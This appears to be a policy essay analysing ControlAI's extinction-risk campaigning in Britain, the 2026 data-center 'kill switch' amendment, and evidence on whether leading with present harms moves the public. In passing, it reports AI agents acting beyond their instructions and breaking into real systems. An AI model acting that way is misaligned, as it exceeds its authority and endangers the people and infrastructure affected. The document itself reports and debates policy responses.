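Alfour argues more broadly that indirect work draws money and talent away from warning people about extinction. People worried about extinction can fund safety research, test models for a government institute, or run awareness campaigns that never mention it. Each choice is easy to defend, but if everyone makes one of them, nobody tells the public and its representatives about the danger. Alfour counts ControlAI's deepfake campaign among the group's earlier, less direct efforts, which it took on partly to get its funding started. He also argues on moral grounds that people who work on AI policy and believe AI could kill everyone should say so, even if another message would be more effective.

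Critics replied that signatures are weak evidence of influence. One counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112 supporters, and looked up five of the 35 at random. Ben Lake had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing about AI or comments on deepfakes, sexualized images made with Grok, or the effect of data centers on the climate. Around the same time, 33 members signed a motion to restrict AI chatbots, which suggests that a few dozen will sign most statements critical of AI. Another critic doubted that a politician who signs a vague statement would also vote for a law that costs companies a lot of money.

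Alfour answered that he had been rebutting the claim that politicians could not hear about extinction. The signatures do show that claim is false, but they are much weaker evidence that ControlAI's approach does more good than, say, lobbying for a larger AI Security Institute, because nobody has measured what the alternatives would achieve with the same money.

The exchange also showed a risk in starting from present harms. One critic called the deepfake campaign misleading and suspected that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour rejected the charge, pointing out that most people consider sexual deepfakes deeply wrong whatever they think about extinction. But a group known mainly for its fear of superintelligence will face this suspicion whenever it campaigns on something else. The group can answer the suspicion more easily if it would support the same law even without a risk of extinction.

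### ControlAI and eight other British campaigns

In a 2026 analysis, lgonza and a co-author compared the extinction-risk campaign with eight others in Britain. They measured how quickly each campaign recruited named supporters and how many staff it needed. Both belong to the Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found. They disclose these ties and say that ControlAI had a chance to comment on their draft.

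The monthly rates below come from dividing their totals by each campaign's length.

| Campaign | Legislators | Length | Per month | What legislators did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | 9.8 | Signed a motion for a climate law |
| ControlAI on extinction risk | 125 | 16 months | 7.8 | Signed a statement |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 months | 7.3 | Backed a referendum on EU membership |
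| Zero Hour | 246 | 5.5 years | 3.7 | Backed a climate and nature bill |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 | 3 years | 1.4 | Signed letters against net-zero policies |
| Results UK | 375 | 40 years | 0.8 | Joined parliamentary groups |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 0.7 | Joined a caucus |

The other two campaigns recruited local councillors and voters, so their totals are not comparable. Lgonza and the co-author conclude that ControlAI was the fastest in the group or close to it. It had only about three people working on the British parliament, compared with an estimated 10 to 20 for Friends of the Earth. They add that climate change and EU membership were already familiar subjects when those campaigns began, whereas few politicians anywhere had publicly endorsed a statement on AI extinction risk.

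These comparisons support a modest claim about recruitment. Joining a caucus, signing a motion and backing a particular bill are different commitments, and the analysts themselves rated how demanding each one was. They rated ControlAI's request as "high", though its statement mostly repeats a government promise. The comparison also omits the deepfake campaign, which had the same organizer and recruited at least as fast.

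According to the analysis, ControlAI started from zero parliamentary contacts in December 2024. That is hard to reconcile with the support it had from 64 legislators six months earlier. Some of them lost their seats in the July election, but members of the House of Lords and the devolved parliaments were not up for election then.

ControlAI's briefings seem fairly persuasive. About 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. At that rate, its more than 160 meetings would account for about 78 of the 125 signatures. The other signatories probably signed by email or before their meeting began, so not every supporter had heard the full case.

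A campaign can also recruit supporters without changing the law. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008, about three and a half years after Friends of the Earth launched its campaign. The People's Pledge contributed to the referendum on EU membership. ControlAI's closest equivalent to these results so far is an amendment.

### The amendment of March 2026

On March 18, 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed adding a "kill switch" to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill to protect essential services from cyberattacks. ControlAI had helped draft the amendment, known as New Clause 12, and Computer Weekly reported the group's backing. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored the amendment.

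The proposal would have allowed regulations letting a minister order a data center, or AI systems running there, to be shut down in an emergency. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped compromise an important computer system, and that this posed a catastrophic risk to infrastructure, national security or human life. Data centers would have had to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and rehearse one. The full text appears in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

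Superintelligence appears only near the end of the clause, in a list of possible causes that the government would have to consider in reports every six months. ControlAI had recruited its supporters by talking about extinction, but the amendment started from a danger that a cybersecurity bill already covered.

The House of Commons debated the clause along with many others on June 16 but never voted on it. The three amendments that went to a vote all failed, and the bill then passed without a formal vote, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

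Members of both houses revived the kill switch idea later that summer, and the government rejected it in September. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes a BBC report in which the Cabinet Office objected that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who fears superintelligence as much as ControlAI does, agreed that a British switch would offer little protection against systems built in the United States. Their objection applies whether campaigners introduce the proposal through present harms or through superintelligence.

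On September 4, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill as govt weighs extra* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were also exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national-security risks. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on October 12, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), said the government was considering how the bill could address loss of control, including through reports of near misses. The minister began with deepfake fraud, nudification tools and cyberattacks, then turned to AI agents that act beyond their instructions.

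Within days, the government proposed a clause of its own. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) says it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests, and impose sanctions if they refuse. A developer could come under the bill if an energy company or data center relied on its model. Smith opposes the clause and reads it more broadly than the minister's statement suggests. Smith expected October 26 to be Parliament's only real chance to examine it.

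If the clause survives, Britain will gain some power over frontier developers through a bill about hospitals, energy and water. ControlAI may deserve some credit, since its supporters had raised the subject in the same bill months earlier. But the government had other reasons to act, because AI agents had since broken into real systems and public alarm had grown.

### The case for leading with nearer harms

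A technology founder new to AI safety argued in 2026 that campaigners trying to mobilize the public should not open with extinction. The founder reasons that elected officials respond to organized voters, and that voters organize around things they can see. Once people care about a chatbot that harms children, they may be more willing to learn why developers cannot fully control their models. The founder does not want anyone to stop working on catastrophic risk, and praises ControlAI's briefings of legislators.

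The founder compares the largest march yet by the campaign group PauseAI, held in London in February 2026, with a petition against a data center in a small Pennsylvania town. About 300 people marched, while more than 1,800 signed the petition, and the data center did not go ahead. But marching takes far more effort than signing, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. ControlAI's messages have also persuaded people to take small actions. Its British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians and journalists, although lgonza and the co-author credit those emails with only five to ten signatures from legislators.

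Opening with extinction might be a poor choice for psychological reasons. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) name three barriers: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and they find nothing in talk of extinction to connect with their own lives. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to involve the public in AI policy.

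The main evidence for the founder's view is a randomized trial that the Social Change Lab, a British research group, ran with 3,467 adults in March 2026. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers measured their willingness to act. On an index of 0 to 100, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

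Because the top harm scored 100, the index probably scores the harms relative to one another. If so, a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act, or that reading about extinction had almost no effect. The trial measured reactions soon after reading, so it cannot show who would still be campaigning a year later. It is still better evidence than an opinion poll, because the researchers assigned the texts at random and gave people something real to sign.

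The founder also argues that public support keeps a law in force. Britain's Online Safety Act grew out of campaigns about children, including one by the father of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died after seeing content about self-harm online. Critics have attacked its age checks, and more than half a million people signed a petition to repeal it, but the government has extended it, including to AI chatbots. The Act shows that a law can expand well beyond the harm that prompted it, though so far it has expanded to other online harms, not to the training of frontier models.

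### The Seismic Foundation's figures

The founder also cites a Seismic Foundation finding that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, even though campaigners were talking more about existential risk. If that is right, the warnings are failing or even backfiring.

The comparison is doubtful. Seismic Foundation describes its 2025 study as a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe. A single survey cannot measure a two-year change, so the 67% presumably comes from an earlier poll, but it is unclear which one. Unless both polls used the same wording, answer options and countries, the difference could come from how the polls were done. For example, more people will say they are concerned about losing control when asked directly than will pick it from a list as one of their main worries.

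The Seismic results show how much wording matters. About 70% of respondents wanted humans to stay in control of decisions, which suggests that the public still cares about control. Polls from autumn 2026 also found widespread worry about human survival. Even if concern had fallen, that would not show that talk of extinction caused the fall.

The survey is more useful as a picture of public concerns in 2025. Respondents expected AI to damage relationships, make it harder for their children to find work and increase inequality. The most common worry, shared by 60%, was that AI would replace human relationships. But harm to relationships scored well below job losses and environmental harms in the Social Change Lab trial, which suggests that the most common worry is not always the one most likely to move people to act.

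### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some researchers and advocates who work on bias or deepfakes object that warnings about extinction distract from the people AI is already hurting. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits, and then reported how worried they were about various risks.

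Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without reducing their concern about immediate ones. People were much more worried about immediate harms than catastrophic ones, whichever headlines they had read. These results are strong evidence against the idea that a person has a fixed amount of worry about AI to divide up.

The experiments do not rule out other kinds of distraction. A survey respondent can be very worried about two things at once, but committees have limited time for hearings and newspapers have limited space on the front page. Reading a few headlines is also very different from hearing the same message for years.

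No published experiment appears designed to test the reverse effect, which is whether a campaign about deepfakes or chatbots makes people more or less willing to support limits on frontier models. This question matters more to frontier-safety campaigners. Concern might spread from deepfakes or chatbots to frontier models, as the founder's plan requires, or people might feel that a deepfake law has dealt with AI.

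No experiment appears to have compared the two messages on legislators either. The nearest is a 2023 study by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Daniel Schiff, who worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. Stories engaged the legislators about as well as expert information did, and both did better than a plain introduction to the think tank. The study measured responses to emails rather than votes, and it did not test warnings about extinction. ControlAI could compare the two messages itself by randomly choosing which one each legislator hears first.

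### Agreeing on measures for different reasons

Campaigners may not have to choose between emphasizing present harms and emphasizing frontier risks if people with different fears want the same law. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas made this argument in *Bridging the Gap* (2021), using the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a rule without agreeing on why it is right. For example, someone worried about biased hiring software and someone worried about runaway AI could both support independent audits. Stix and Maas acknowledged that such agreements can be fragile.

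California's SB 53 fits the idea well. Its official sponsors included Encode AI, a youth-founded group that began by opposing biased algorithms; an organization that campaigns on economic security; and the Secure AI Project, which concentrates on catastrophic risk. The bill contained something for each of them, including safety frameworks and a plan for a public computing cluster. Supporters of Illinois's frontier law also had different reasons, from concern about present harms to OpenAI's wish for consistent state rules.

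The present-harm laws fit less well. Victims' families, children's groups and politicians from both parties were the most visible supporters of the Take It Down Act and the chatbot laws, and there is little sign that they needed help from people worried about superintelligence. Members of ControlAI's deepfake coalition had joined to stop deepfakes, which gave them no particular reason to support limits on training. Utah's HB 286 covered both present harms and frontier safety, but it failed.

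Groups with different priorities can oppose a bill together more easily than they can write one. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, after children's advocates, state officials, musicians and AI-safety groups had objected to it. Each group wanted to protect different state laws, and they did not have to agree on what those laws should contain.

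Data centers may test how long an alliance between frontier-safety campaigners and people fighting present harms can last. More than 800 local groups in 49 states are organizing against data centers, mostly over electricity, water and noise. Campaigners who want to slow frontier training could join them. But if a company supplies its own power, recycles its water and pays the town generously, the neighbors may accept the deal, and the training will go ahead.
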